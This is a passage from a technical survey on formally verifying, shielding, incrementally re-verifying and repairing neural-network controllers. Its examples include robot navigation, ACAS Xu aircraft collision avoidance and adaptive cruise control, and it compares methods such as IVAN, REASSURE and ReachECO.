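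For Particle World, the formal checks took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on a 160-processor cluster, and the other preparations took minutes. The table gives the range over five policies for each task. Computing time is relative to running the policy without a shield.

| | Particle World | Mapless navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on which the selective shield ran | 29–45% | 1–62% |
| Computing time, shield always on | 31–40 times | 4.4–4.8 times |
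| Computing time, selective shield | 13–22 times | 1.5–3.6 times |
| Time saved | 41–65% | 21–71% |

In the navigation task, three policies needed the shield on fewer than 4% of steps, while the other two needed it on more than half. A designer could therefore combine the two methods by picking the policy that needs the least shielding from those that perform equally well.

The guarantee is weaker for navigation, because Corsi and colleagues skipped Marabou's checks there to save time and relied on ε-ProVe's probabilistic estimates. Their published procedure also has a gap, since it relabels a box as unsafe only if Marabou finds a counterexample. A box on which Marabou times out must count as unsafe too, or the shield could be off where the policy has not been proved safe.

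### The price of a false alarm

A false alarm in Trainify leads to more training, but here it leads only to an unnecessary call to the shield, which checks the action and lets it through. This is why the clustering step can merge some safe states into the unsafe boxes. In Particle World, comparing how often the shield ran with how often a permanently active shield changed an action suggests that between two-thirds and seven-eighths of the calls used computing time without changing the agent's behaviour. The opposite error, labelling an unsafe box safe, switches the shield off where the policy needs it.

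A false alarm can matter more when the correction is built differently. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, used the unsafe regions to construct a control barrier function, a quantity that stays positive as long as the robot is safe. Theirs is

h = (distance to the obstacle)² − (safe distance)².

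The controller requires the rate of change of h to be at least −αh, where α is a positive constant. Far from the obstacle, h is large, so the robot may approach quickly. At the safe distance h is 0, so the robot may not come any closer. If the policy's action breaks this condition, an optimiser finds the smallest change to the robot's speed and turning rate that restores it.

In tests of three policies on a physical Turtlebot 3, this layer reduced collisions from 24.9% to 0% and raised the success rate from 72.7% to 100%. But the unsafe regions also help set the safe distance, so a region marked unsafe by mistake can make the robot take a detour. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues accept such mistakes for the sake of caution. They also searched for unsafe regions only around failures recorded during training, so they could have missed weaknesses that did not appear during training.

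### What a shield has to know

To judge an action, a shield needs correct safety rules and a model of how the robot moves. The rules must also permit at least one action in every state, a requirement called realizability. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) check realizability before the robot runs.

Kim and colleagues' first navigation shield had rules that eliminated collisions, but the robots often moved back and forth in front of an obstacle until time ran out. To prevent this, they added a rule against repeating a recent action in the same place. When the shield stored the last 100 moves and treated many similar actions as the same, it ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. When it distinguished actions much more finely, this never happened in 500 episodes, but the formal check showed that it still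 could.

Kim and colleagues also tested the complete shield on a policy from which they had withheld lidar readings. The shield cut the policy's collision rate from 78% to about 1% and raised its success rate from 22% to 69%. The remaining collisions were with obstacles that the lidar beams had missed, a limitation that Corsi and colleagues also acknowledge for their navigation task.

As the back-and-forth movement shows, shielding can invalidate some proofs. The network stays the same, so anything proved about its individual decisions remains true. But the shield changes some of the robot's actions, which changes the states it enters next. A proof that the original robot never gets stuck doesn't apply to the shielded one, so the designer has to verify the network and shield together. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues note a related difficulty. If a corrective layer learns its safety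 rule from data, someone has to verify that rule too.

### Shielding a robot driven by a large model

Verifiers cannot handle the vision and language models that now control some robots. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) avoids this problem by splitting the policy in two. The large model condenses camera images and instructions into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network, with two layers of 32 neurons, combines this list with readings from safety sensors and chooses the action. The verifier examines only the small network and requires each property to hold for every possible list, so the result doesn't depend on the large model's accuracy.

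In four simulated tests, ε-ProVe certified between 79% and 99% of the small network's input space, allowing for up to 0.5% error in the certified part. With a shield covering the rest, the robots committed no violations. In three tests, the success rate fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. In the other, an indoor task with a ready-made vision-language model, it fell from 80.1% to 68.2%. ε-ProVe had certified 91.2% of the space in that test and the shield changed only 1.13% of the actions, so a few corrections at critical moments can evidently make a whole run fail.

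Corsi, Kim and Fox prove a limit on this loss:

loss ≤ T × D × U × R,

where T is the number of steps, U is the uncertified share of the space, R is the highest possible return, and D measures how strongly the robot's visits concentrate in particular states. D equals 1 if the visits are spread evenly and is otherwise larger. For the indoor task, T is 500 and U is 0.088, so the limit is at least 44 times the highest possible return. It rules out nothing in practice, and a designer has to measure the loss by running the shielded robot.

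They also tested a physical indoor robot in 18 runs with the shield and 18 without it. The robot reached its target in 61.1% of runs either way, but it collided in 27.8% of the runs without the shield and in none with it. The difference is large for such a small test, though a robot that collides in 10% of its runs would have about a 15% chance of completing 18 runs without a collision.

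## Aircraft collision avoidance: verifying again after a network is changed

Selecting or shielding a policy doesn't change its weights, but designers often need to change them to correct a fault, train on new data or make the network smaller. They then have to prove the network's properties again, and with early tools a single proof could take hours. Researchers have tried to reuse parts of the old proof and to retrain networks in ways that keep it valid. A common test case is a set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

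### From a decision table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the positions, headings and speeds of its own aircraft and an intruder to choose one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5° per second and a strong turn is 3° per second.

The system's designers described encounters as a decision problem with known probabilities and solved it by dynamic programming, not reinforcement learning. Dynamic programming calculates the long-term value of each action in every state. This produced a table that scores the five advisories in 120 million states. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) that the table took up more than 2 gigabytes even after being thinned out, which was too much for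 certified aircraft hardware.

They therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, which reduced storage to 2.4 megabytes. This was supervised learning, with the table's scores as the targets, but the network is still a policy.

When two advisories have similar scores, a small error in either score can change which advisory is given. With an ordinary squared-error loss, the network matched the table's turning advisories in only 72% to 74% of states. Julian and colleagues then increased the penalty for underestimating the best advisory's score or overestimating the others, which raised the figure to between 90% and 94%. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency.

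A later version uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, and five outputs, one per advisory. The recommended advisory is the one with the lowest output.

Katz and colleagues made these networks well known in 2017 by verifying them with Reluplex. In a preliminary comparison, Reluplex solved all eight simple queries within four hours each, while five general-purpose solvers each solved at most three. The networks suit this kind of test because they are small, come from a real application and have properties that are easy to understand. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), on verifying convolutional networks, still cites the ACAS Xu result as a sign that the technique could work on real-world networks.

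### An intruder straight ahead

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks. Property 3 says that a network must not advise clear of conflict when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. Its precondition has four parts:

- The intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away.
- It lies within 0.06 radians, or about 3.4°, of straight ahead.
- Its heading differs from the aircraft's own by at least 3.10 radians, so it is flying in nearly the opposite direction.
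- The aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960.

The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. The property applies to 42 of the 45 networks, all except the three used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have at least 60 seconds before they lose vertical separation. Reluplex proved it for all 42 in 7.8 hours total, or about 11 minutes per network.

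The proof concerns a single decision by the network. At these speeds the aircraft would cover 1,800 feet in less than a second, so the turn the network advises might not prevent a collision. Katz and colleagues leave the question of whether the closed-loop system avoids collisions to later work.

Property 8 failed for the one network it applies to, which is used when the previous advisory was weak left and the aircraft are far apart vertically. For certain intruders behind the aircraft, that network should advise either weak left again or clear of conflict. Reluplex found a counterexample after 11 hours, and Katz and colleagues planned to remove the fault by retraining.

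Zhang's group later criticised this order of work. Four of the other properties also apply to that network, and retraining it could break any of them that it satisfies. The other 44 networks could not be affected, since they share no weights with the retrained one.

### Why the old proof no longer applies

A branch-and-bound proof consists of a list of cases that together cover every input and a bound on the output in each case. After an update, the cases still cover every input, but the bounds depend on the weights and may now be wrong.

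An example from Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, shows the difference. Its bounds are those of a network with two hidden neurons,

h1 = ReLU(−2x), h2 = ReLU(x), y = h1 + h2,

where x lies between −5 and 3 and y must stay between −2 and 12. Over the whole range, h1 is at most 10 and h2 at most 3. Interval propagation therefore gives an upper bound of 13, which is inconclusive. If the verifier splits the range at −1, y lies between 2 and 10 on the left and between 0 and 5 on the right, which proves the property.

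Now suppose an update changes the weight from −2 to −2.1. At x = −5 the output rises to 10.5, which exceeds the old bound of 10, but the property still holds. If the weight changes to −2.5 instead, the output there is 12.5 and the property fails. Both updates break the old bound, so the old proof can't be used to tell which one preserves the property.

### Old splits and ranges of weights

Wei and Liu want to verify networks that keep learning while in use, so their verifier has to finish between one update and the next. Their first method keeps the old splits and recomputes only the bounds. In the example, the verifier reuses the split at −1 instead of searching for a good one. This saves a lot of time, because repeated splitting and bounding took up to 99.4% of the running time in one of their tests.

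Their second method verifies a range of networks in advance by replacing each weight with an interval. If the weight −2 is replaced with the interval from −2.1 to −1.9, the output lies between 1.9 and 10.5 on the left and between 0 and 5.1 on the right. Both ranges are within the limits, so the property holds for every weight in the interval. After an update, the verifier only has to check that the new weight is still in the interval. Other researchers have used a similar idea to certify regions of a policy's weights before training continues.

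Wei and Liu tested both methods on a network that predicts a person's movements from their recent velocities. The network has 100 neurons per hidden layer, and Wei and Liu updated its weights by gradient descent at each of 100 time steps. The predicted velocities and accelerations had to stay within set limits.

| Method | Average time | Share of inputs verified |
|---|---|---|
| Starting afresh | 11.55 s | 93.70% |
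| Keeping the old splits | 3.90 s | 93.67% |
| Old splits and interval weights | 0.43 s | 93.14% |

When they updated only the last layer, they could also keep the bounds for the earlier layers, and the time fell from 11.4 to 0.12 seconds. None of these runs proved the property for every input, and even the slowest method left about 6% of the inputs unsettled.

Intervals work best for small updates. A wider interval covers more updates but loosens the bounds, so the verifier can settle fewer cases.

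The test can also reject a harmless update. Suppose that in the example the weight −2 changes to −2.5, and the output layer multiplies h1 by 0.8 instead of 1. Since 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, the network still computes the same function. But −2.5 lies outside the verified interval, so the verifier has to repeat its calculation. Wider intervals would not help, because any pair of intervals that contains both the old and the new values also allows −2.5 with a multiplier of 1, and a network with those values breaks the property.

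### Reusing the search tree

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues developed IVAN, a tool that reuses the splits more selectively (*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, 2023). Branch and bound produces a search tree that has the whole verification problem at its root and branches at every split. In a completed proof, the leaves are the cases in which the bounds proved the property.

IVAN starts verifying the updated network at the leaves of the old tree. In a small example by Ugare and colleagues, the tree has nine nodes, five of them leaves, so IVAN computes bounds five times instead of the nine needed to verify the updated network from scratch.

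IVAN also removes splits that helped little. It measures how much each split improved the bound in its two branches and takes the smaller improvement. If this is below a threshold, IVAN deletes the split and keeps only one of the two subtrees beneath it. In the example, this leaves a tree with three leaves, so the verifier computes bounds only three times.

If a leaf is inconclusive for the new network, IVAN splits it further. It chooses the ReLU with the highest value of

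α × usual estimate + (1 − α) × (average improvement on the old network − threshold),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the verifier's usual estimate counts. All the bounds come from the new weights. A poor choice of splits can therefore waste time, but it cannot lead to a false proof.

Most of the experiments concerned quantization, which stores the weights as 16-bit or 8-bit integers to save memory and time. Verification with IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting afresh on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu (both geometric means). For the ACAS Xu queries with larger trees, verifying the 16-bit networks took 305 seconds from scratch and 32 seconds with IVAN. The largest gain was on a query about handwritten digits, which took 75.5 seconds from scratch and 1.7 seconds with IVAN, a factor of 43. Pruning had cut the tree for that query from 345 nodes to 28.

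The speedup was small for easy queries. On the same digit classifier, 83 of the 100 queries ran less than 1.2 times as fast as before, but together they took only 16 seconds.

Larger updates are a more serious problem. Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by 2%, 5% or 10% and measured IVAN's average speedup over 100 queries per network. A value below 1 means IVAN was slower than verifying from scratch.

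| Image classifier | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Objects, convolutional | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Objects, wide | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Objects, deep | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

After a large change, the old tree no longer suits the new network. Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2% changes are larger overall than those from practical updates such as fine-tuning. They did not test fine-tuning, so the speedup for a retrained policy is unknown.

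For updates to the last layer alone, they prove a limit within which the old tree is certain to work. For a property that requires one output to stay positive, it is

size of the weight change ≤ margin / largest size of the last hidden layer's output.

Both sizes are Euclidean lengths, the square root of the sum of squares. If the old proof left a margin of 2 and the hidden layer's output has a length of at most 10, the tree works for any change of size 0.2 or less. Both numbers come from over-approximations, which underestimate the margin and overestimate the outputs. The tree may therefore work for larger changes too, and IVAN can try it on them because IVAN keeps splitting if the bounds are inconclusive.

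### Training against a stored certificate

IVAN can show that an update has broken a property, but it doesn't help the designer prevent this. In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) try to keep the proof valid while the network learns.

The method stores a certificate with the network for each proved property. The certificate gives a range for every neuron. If all the values in one layer lie within their ranges, the values in the next layer do too, and the ranges in the last layer imply the property. Anyone can check the certificate one layer at a time without repeating the full verification.

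Retraining then makes use of the certificate in three ways. The program first draws a few inputs from the region that the property covers, labels them with the old network's answers and adds them to the training data. During training, it adds a penalty whenever an input from that region pushes a neuron out of its stored range. For a neuron with value v, the penalty is

(v − middle of the range)²

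outside the range and zero inside it. After each round of training, the program checks the ranges again. If some no longer hold, it tries to verify the property afresh. If that also fails, it adjusts the biases to bring the neurons back into range, a step that Pham and Sun call clipping.

They trained their own 45 networks for ACAS Xu, of which 42 provably satisfied property 3. Unlike the original networks, theirs give the recommended advisory the highest score, so property 3 now means that clear of conflict must not have the highest score. They then retrained each of the 42 on examples of intruders at least 36,000 feet away, for which the right advisory is clear of conflict, the same advisory that property 3 prohibits at close range.

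### Clipping one network

In one network, the property failed after retraining. In the original certificate, the score for "clear of conflict" was at most 1.75 and the score for "weak right turn" was at least 2.04, so "clear of conflict" could never have the highest score.

The table shows what happened to these two scores. Its third and fifth columns follow from the figures Pham and Sun give for this network. The third column shows the range of each score after retraining but before the network adds the bias.

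| Score | Stored range | After retraining, without bias | Relaxed range | Biases that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −3.35 to 1.75 | −3.22 to 2.89 | −6.70 to 1.75 | −3.48 to −1.14 |
| Weak right | 2.04 to 2.39 | 0.70 to 2.43 | 2.04 to 4.77 | 1.34 to 2.34 |

Both ranges had become wider than the stored ones, and a bias can shift a range but not narrow it, so no bias could fit them inside the stored ranges. But the stored ranges were stricter than necessary. The property holds as long as weak right scores higher than clear of conflict, so it still holds if clear of conflict scores even lower or weak right even higher. The program found this weaker condition with a logical technique called Craig interpolation and relaxed the two ranges accordingly.

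It then set each bias to the midpoint of its allowed interval, which is −2.31 for clear of conflict and 1.84 for weak right. The clear-of-conflict score is now at most 0.58 and the weak-right score is at least 2.54, and the network satisfies property 3 again. Its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.2%.

A smaller correction would have been enough, because any positive gap between the scores satisfies the property and the new gap is 1.96. The excess matters because changing a bias also affects states that the correction was not meant for, as in the network with two hidden neurons. When Pham and Sun relaxed the ranges further, accuracy dropped quickly.

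### How often properties survived

Pham and Sun compared their method with ordinary retraining, both without any of the original training data and with 20% of it. Besides ACAS Xu, they tested classifiers for digits (MNIST) and objects (CIFAR10), which they trained on half the classes and then retrained on the other half. The properties for these classifiers require that tiny changes to an image don't change its label. A fourth network predicts income from census data, and its prediction must not depend on gender. The table gives the number of properties that still held, with accuracy in brackets.

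| Task | Before | Ordinary | Ordinary, some old data | Certified | Certified, some old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 42 | 37 (89.3%) | 42 (90.8%) | 42 (89.4%) | 42 (90.7%) |
| Digits | 25 | 0 (46.9%) | 23 (93.0%) | 25 (74.7%) | 25 (93.2%) |
| Objects | 25 | 0 (37.0%) | 4 (46.8%) | 25 (33.0%) | 25 (39.8%) |
| Census | 10 | 10 (81.9%) | 10 (84.1%) | 10 (82.6%) | 10 (84.1%) |

After ordinary retraining, the verifier DeepPoly could no longer prove the property for five of 42 ACAS Xu networks. Some of these five may still satisfy it, because DeepPoly is incomplete and can fail to prove a property that holds. Keeping a fifth of the old data for retraining preserved the property in all 42 networks and gave slightly higher accuracy than using the certificates, so the simpler method was just as good for these networks.

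The certificates mattered most for the object classifier, where using old data preserved only four of 25 properties. Preserving all 25 reduced accuracy from 46.8% to 39.8%.

Most of the benefit came from the extra training inputs. For ACAS Xu, adding just five per network preserved the property in 41 cases, and the network in the example above was the only one in all the main experiments that needed clipping. The penalty can't have contributed much here, because it applies only to inputs in the region that property 3 covers. All the new examples lie tens of thousands of feet from that region, so the penalty acted only through the five extra inputs.

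A certificate protects only the property it covers. In another test, Pham and Sun taught a network two digits at a time and had certificates only for images of 0 and 1. All 25 properties still held after four rounds of retraining without old data, but the network recognised none of the digits from 2 to 7, and its overall accuracy was 34%. After ordinary retraining with some old data, all 25 properties also held, and accuracy was 90%.

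### Finding a break or preventing one

A designer who only needs to know whether an update is safe can use IVAN. Because IVAN is a complete verifier, over-approximation never makes it permanently reject a safe update. Certified retraining is useful when the designer expects an update to break a verified property and is willing to give up some accuracy to prevent it.

With certified retraining, over-approximation can affect the network itself. The penalty discourages any value outside the old ranges, even if the final scores would still satisfy the property. Clipping may also change a network that was already safe, because the program clips whenever DeepPoly fails to prove the property. Using a complete verifier for this check would avoid the unnecessary corrections but take longer.

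The two approaches work well together. Pham and Sun tracked only property 3 on ACAS Xu, so their results don't show whether preserving it damaged other properties, such as property 4, which concerns a slower aircraft directly ahead. A designer would still have to recheck every property that lacks a certificate, and a faster verifier would help with that.

### Reusing conflicts

Some verifiers also record conflicts, which are combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that no input can produce. In the first example of a false alarm, with h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x), the two neurons can never both be active. Once a verifier has recorded this conflict, it can skip the combination.

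*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses conflicts when a later query on the same network is a narrower version of an earlier one, which made the verifier Marabou up to 1.9 times as fast. In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022) reuse proofs between different inputs to a single network. The weights stay the same in both cases, so earlier results still hold.

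A conflict that held in the original network may not hold after an update. If the second neuron becomes ReLU(−x + 0.1), both neurons are active for every x between 0 and 0.1, and a verifier that relied on the old conflict could miss a violation there. *MUC-G4* (2025) uses conflicts from an original network to narrow the search on a version compressed by rounding or removing weights. To remain sound, any such method has to confirm that a conflict still holds for the new weights before using it to skip part of the search.

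### Proving to others that an update was small

A company that updates a network may not want to reveal the weights to the people who rely on the network. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) presents a cryptographic proof that an update stayed within a declared limit, such as a limit on its overall size or on the number of weights it changed. For GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the proof took about six minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check.

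Such a proof shows that the weights changed by no more than a set amount, but the limit this implies on how far the outputs can move can be very loose. The proof could be more useful together with interval weights. If the overall change to a layer is at most 0.01, no single weight in that layer has changed by more than 0.01. If a verifier has already proved a property for all weights within 0.01 of the old ones, outsiders could then be sure that the property still holds without seeing the new weights. But this works only for networks small enough to verify with interval weights, and those in Wei and Liu's main test had just 100 neurons per hidden layer.

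## Cruise control, docking and driving: repairing a controller that fails verification

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Fabian Kresse and colleagues try to repair trained controllers that fail closed-loop verification so that they pass. Their method, ReachECO, changes the policy's action only in selected boxes of the state space.

### A car that is already too fast to brake

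Their main example is adaptive cruise control. A car follows another that drives at constant speed. Every tenth of a second, the policy observes the gap p in metres and the closing speed c in metres per second, and chooses how hard to brake or accelerate. If it brakes at a metres per second squared, one step gives

next p = p − 0.1c + 0.005a

next c = c − 0.1a.

The largest possible a is 100, about ten times what a real car's brakes can achieve, so the distances in this example are short.

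Suppose the gap is 3 metres and closes at 20 metres per second. If the policy does nothing, the gap is 1 metre one step later. Even full braking then leaves a gap of 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5 metres, so a collision is unavoidable. A safety filter that only blocks actions with an immediate collision would not have intervened at 3 metres, because doing nothing would not cause a collision in that step. At 1 metre, it has no safe action to substitute. Braking at 3 metres would have matched the speeds with 1 metre to spare.

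The losing set consists of the states from which no sequence of actions can prevent a violation. Here, the car needs c²/200 metres to match speeds, so the set contains every state where the gap is no larger than that. A designer who knows the losing set can keep the policy out of it by looking only one step ahead, but for most systems nobody knows the set. Computing it exactly can take too long, and no algorithm can always do so for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches.

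### Repairs with guarantees for single decisions

Researchers had already found repairs with formal guarantees for properties of a single decision. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) used a verifier to find the smallest change to one layer's weights that corrects the network's output on a known bad input. A verifier normally keeps the weights fixed and searches for a bad input.

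In their toy network, two hidden neurons compute

h1 = ReLU(x1 − 2x2), h2 = ReLU(2x1 − x2).

Label 1 scores h1 − h2 and label 2 scores h2 − h1. For the input (3, 4), h1 is 0 and h2 is 2, so label 2 scores higher. Suppose label 1 should score at least as high as label 2. Lowering both weights of h2 by 2/7 brings h2 to 0 and produces a tie. Changing each weight by less than 2/7 would not be enough. But the same repair lowers label 2's score for the input (4, 3) from 5 to 3. Even the smallest change that works can alter outputs for other inputs, and Goldberger and colleagues say only that it is less likely to do so.

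To repair a whole property, the method corrects the known bad inputs, runs the verifier, adds any new counterexamples to the list and repeats. The property is guaranteed only if this process converges.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) made the correction step much faster. A weight in a ReLU network helps determine which neurons are active and also scales the values they pass on. The method separates these two roles by using two copies of the network. One copy keeps the old weights and determines which neurons are active, and the other computes the output. For a fixed input, the output then depends linearly on the weights of any single layer in the second copy. A linear program can therefore find the smallest change to that layer that works, or prove that none does, in polynomial time.

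The method can also correct infinitely many inputs at once, because correcting the corners of a region where the network is linear corrects every input in that region. But finding those regions is practical only for one- or two-dimensional sets of inputs.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on the ACAS Xu network that violates property 8, the fault that Katz and colleagues had planned to remove by retraining. They repaired ten two-dimensional slices of the input space in 21 seconds, which also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 other counterexamples. The repaired network still handled all 5,466 sampled inputs that the old network had handled correctly, while fine-tuning broke 650 of them. After 78 minutes, fine-tuning had also not corrected every point it was trained on.

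But a repair can make a network less accurate on other inputs. When Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an image classifier on 752 misclassified photographs, its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning it instead lowered accuracy by 13 to 15 points.

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, limit the change in the network's outputs instead of its weights. Their method, REASSURE, leaves the original network alone and adds a patch network whose output is

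ReLU(p + K·g − K) − ReLU(−p + K·g − K).

Here p is the desired correction and K is at least as large as any value p can take. The function g is 1 inside the faulty region, so the patch adds exactly p there. Outside the region g drops steeply to 0, and the patch adds nothing once g reaches 0.

In the network with two hidden neurons and output |x|, a gradient step that raised the output at x = 1 from 1 to 1.2 broke a proved limit of 1.05 for negative x. REASSURE could instead use p = 0.2x for x between 0 and 1. The output at x = 1 would again be 1.2, but the output for negative x would stay |x|, so the proved limit would still hold.

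Fu and Li prove that if g drops steeply enough, regions that don't touch the repaired one keep their outputs, and neighbouring regions that satisfied the property still satisfy it. The method always finds a repair in polynomial time. The guarantee for neighbouring regions covers only the property under repair, so another property could still fail in those regions or in the repaired one.

In a test on a simplified collision-avoidance network, Fu and Li repaired up to 87 faulty regions and then checked 79 regions that had been correct under a mirrored property. REASSURE broke none of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method broke between 4% and 8% when it repaired 10 to 50 regions, but none when it repaired all 87. However, REASSURE adds an average of 66 parameters per repaired region, so 87 repairs add about 5,700 to a network that started with about 3,000.

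### Fine-tuning with a verifier in the loop

These repairs address only single decisions. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, propose a method for whole trajectories. It searches for starting states that lead to a violation, fine-tunes the policy to remove those violations, and searches again.

Training directly on a counterexample state would require simulating a complete run after every change to the policy, and the gradients through many repeated decisions become unmanageably large. Boetius and Leue therefore train a second network, a safety critic, to predict how close a run from a given state will come to a violation, with negative values indicating an unsafe run. They then train the policy until the critic's prediction is at least zero for every known counterexample.

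A critic can be wrong, so the method retrains it whenever it fails to recognise a counterexample. Retraining can produce an endless loop. While the critic learns about the new policy's failures, it may forget the old policy's, and the repair can then return the policy to its original weights. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data to prevent this.

If the loop ends and its last search used a complete verifier, the policy is safe. The loop is not guaranteed to end or to preserve behaviour elsewhere. Boetius and Leue leave experiments to future work.

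Boetius, Leue and Sutter, in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023), proved that counterexample-guided repair loops always end for linear models and single ReLU neurons if the specification is also linear. They also proved that the loop can run forever for neural networks if the property covers an unbounded set of inputs. Controllers usually have bounded inputs, so this result leaves open whether repairing them always ends. In practice the loops usually end, but the researchers say the reasons are not yet well understood.

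### How ReachECO finds a repair

ReachECO requires a policy that takes the same action throughout each box of states, as the policies of Trainify and BBReach do. Kresse and colleagues call these boxes policy cells. Their policies are differentiable weightless controllers, which are trained by gradient descent but end up as small lookup tables of true and false values that can run directly as a digital circuit. "ECO" stands for engineering change order, a chip designer's term for a small patch to a finished circuit.

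ReachECO first computes the reachable sets one box at a time, as BBReach does. The sets include the states between two decisions, since a car can hit something before the policy acts again.

A box fails if the states in between might be unsafe or if the next states might lie in the known part of the losing set. At first, this part may contain only the unsafe states.

For every failing box, ReachECO searches for a different action. In the cruise control example, no action works at a gap of 1 metre and a closing speed of 20 metres per second. The search therefore moves back one step, to the gap of 3 metres, where it must find two safe steps instead of one, and braking twice works. When the search uses boxes instead of exact states, one action can lead to several boxes, and the search must find a safe continuation from each of them.

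A repair may at first only postpone the collision. From a gap of 7 metres and a closing speed of 40, full braking is safe for two steps, but the cars collide in the third. The next forward pass finds this failure, and the search goes back further. When ReachECO shows that every action from a box leads into the losing set, it adds that box to the set, which shortens later searches.

Fixing one failure might require a car to steer left in a cell where fixing another requires it to steer right, but each cell can have only one action. ReachECO therefore stores all the safe continuations it has found for each failure, not just the first. A constraint solver then looks for one action per cell that satisfies every requirement and stays close to the original policy. If there is no solution, ReachECO goes back to an earlier step for some of the conflicting requirements. It returns "unknown" only when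 it can't resolve a failure even at the starting states.

The finished patch checks whether the current state lies in a repaired cell. If it does, the patch adds a stored correction to the policy's output. Otherwise it adds zero, which leaves the action in every other cell unchanged.

### Why unchanged cells still need checking

Keeping the controller's action unchanged in a given state is not enough to preserve a closed-loop property. After the repaired car brakes twice from 3 metres, it is 1 metre behind the other car and moving at the same speed. The old car never reached that state from 3 metres, so the earlier analysis may not have covered it. If the unchanged policy accelerates hard in that state, one step later the gap is half a metre and closing at 10 metres per second, and even full braking cannot prevent a collision.

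ReachECO therefore recomputes the reachable sets from the earliest step the patch could have affected. A REASSURE patch would need the same check in a closed loop, because its guarantee covers the network's outputs, not the states the system visits.

### Soundness, termination and relative completeness

Kresse and colleagues prove three results about the procedure. One is soundness, which means that if ReachECO returns a controller, no real trajectory from the starting set becomes unsafe within the verified number of steps. If the reachable set has stopped growing by then, the controller is safe forever. Both guarantees assume that the equations of motion are right and that the computed sets contain every possible state.

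ReachECO also always terminates if there are finitely many cells, actions and time steps. Each failure produces a demand that the current policy violates, so the method rules out at least one of finitely many policies. It sometimes drops an older demand to resolve a conflict, but never one that begins at the starting states, which prevents it from looping forever.

The completeness result is weaker. Suppose some policy on the same cells would pass the verifier's check, including its test against the losing set that ReachECO has built up. If the search tries that policy's actions, ReachECO will return a certified controller, though not necessarily that one. A policy that is safe in reality but fails the check because of over-approximation doesn't count. Trying every action would satisfy the condition on the search, but Kresse and colleagues call this largely aspirational because there can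 be so many actions. The termination and completeness proofs also assume that the constraint solver always finds a solution when one exists, so a solver that times out could miss a repair.

### Five methods on the cruise controller

Kresse and colleagues trained five cruise controllers with PPO. Over 1,000 simulated runs each, the controllers collided in 12% to 33% of runs. After ReachECO repaired them using the exact losing set, none collided. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, probably in large part because each collision subtracts 2,000 points from the reward.

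Two of the four methods compared with ReachECO fine-tune the policy in a loop with a verifier. After each failed check, the program collects states in which the policy should have braked, labels them with full braking and trains the policy on them. It also trains on 100,000 safe decisions by the original policy to preserve the rest of the policy's behaviour. One loop uses the verifier BBReach on the same five controllers. The other uses NCubeV, a verifier for ReLU networks, on conventional policies.

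The third method uses REASSURE to patch the regions where the verifier, NCubeV, finds failures. The fourth, STLGym, continues reinforcement learning for 200,000 steps with a new reward based on the smallest gap so far in the run.

The table also includes a second version of ReachECO that was given only the definition of a collision, not the exact losing set. Actions range from −1 to 1. The last two columns give the share of states in which the action changed and the average size of the change over all states.

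| Method | Losing set given | Certificate | Time | States changed | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Fine-tuning with BBReach | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Fine-tuning with NCubeV | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| REASSURE with NCubeV | Yes | Not checked | 88 s | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| ReachECO, braking only | No | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
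| STLGym | No | No | 47 s | 41.4% | 0.151 |

The times for REASSURE and STLGym cover only the repair, because no successful verification followed.

The fairest comparison is between ReachECO and the BBReach loop, which started from the same controllers and the same losing set. Fine-tuning changed the action in nearly every state, even though half of each training batch consisted of the original policy's safe decisions. The average change was nine times as large as ReachECO's. This supports the objection by Zhang's group that further training has widespread side effects. But both fine-tuning loops reached a certificate, and Kresse and colleagues don't report whether the other changes made the driving better or worse.

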